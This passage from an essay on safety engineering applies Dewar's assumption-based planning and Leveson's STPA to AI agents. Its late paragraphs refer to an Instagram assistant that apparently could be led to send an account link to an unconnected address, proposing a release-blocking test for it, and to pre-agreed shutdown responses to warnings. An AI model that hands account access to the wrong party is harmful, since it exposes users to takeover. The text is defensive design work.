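Dewar admits that it is hard to count surprises that did not happen. He reports that a typical exercise uncovers one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, which often amazes the planners. In late 2000, his team pointed out that a manufacturer's planners seemed to be assuming the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so properly. The company was not fully prepared, but it was less surprised than it might have been. Dewar and colleagues had suggested in 1993 that the practical test of a planning method is whether planners find it useful. The method succeeded by that standard, but planners can find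 an exercise useful even if it doesn't improve the outcome.

The evidence for STPA appears stronger. Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons it found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus others that often involved software, at much lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive. Their best evidence comes from cases in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. This is close to a blind test, so it avoids much of the hindsight that affects the Instagram list.

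People still use STPA on large systems. A September 2025 study listed by MIT examined health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and traced many failures to how people govern and maintain the technology rather than to the technology alone.

The most concrete result on leading indicators comes from a drinking water plant, where researchers used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs. They found 43, of which the staff already used six. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The result does not show whether the new signs prevented any accidents. Leveson describes her own success in documenting TCAS as anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluation.

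She also describes lists that did not help. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle programme before it lost *Columbia* in 2003, and none of them helped to predict the accident. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial disasters, an audit two years earlier had noted most of the practices that led to the leak, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, it also raised the threshold for the high-temperature alarm. OpenAI's responders also missed a chance to act on a warning when they let the run continue after the alert on 27 June.

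Leveson wants designers to choose the response to each warning in advance, and sometimes to make an independent group responsible for it, because people under pressure to finish a project can easily find reasons to dismiss a warning. A warning is harder to dismiss if everybody has already agreed that it means switching off the tool.

### Incomplete, costly and soon out of date

No list of assumptions is complete, as Dewar concedes. A dinner can fail because of a kitchen strike or, in theory, a meteorite. He suggests showing the list to outsiders, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because a newcomer may add something that seemed too obvious to mention. For an AI office assistant, a useful outsider might be a receptionist or a new employee, who still notices which tasks are oddly difficult. An incomplete list can do harm if managers treat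 it as proof that the system is safe, so the note should stay on it.

The effort depends on how much the designers try to cover. Leveson argues that engineers already think about most of the assumptions and only need to write them down, and says that documenting TCAS took no unreasonable effort. That may be true of a new aircraft device whose designers are all working on it, but it is less true of an office system that has grown for 20 years. Dewar and colleagues set no maximum but consider 2,000 assumptions clearly too many. They advise planners to cut the list reluctantly and with the agreement of the organisation's leaders, since a deleted assumption may be the one that fails.

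Designers can start from the actions an agent can take and the data it can read, and list only the assumptions that those affect. Meta would have had to analyse only the Instagram functions that the assistant could call. A small company that connects an assistant to one calendar might finish in an afternoon. Giving an agent fewer tools also shortens the list, which is another reason to do it.

Improving models are a harder problem because they can make a list out of date without anyone changing the older system. A CAPTCHA that stopped every agent in January may stop few by December. Dewar and colleagues require planners to choose a time horizon, because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough period. For a company's own assistant, a sensible horizon might be the next change of model or tools. Nobody will tell the company when a customer's agent gets a new model, so the company has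 to rely on signposts and a fixed review date.

Rapid change is also a reason to use the method. Dewar thinks it adds little in a stable world, where fewer assumptions are likely to fail. It is most useful when planners must make many assumptions and some will probably be wrong.

Reviews also help only if their results reach the people making decisions. Engineers assumed that the rubber seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters would fail independently, so that one would hold if another leaked. Leveson writes that tests disproved this many years before *Challenger* broke up in 1986, but nobody updated the database at the centre where the launch decision was made. Software teams can avoid some of these failures by turning an assumption into an automatic test. After every change to the assistant or the recovery code, Meta could again request that a link be sent to an unconnected address, and block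 the release if the link arrived.
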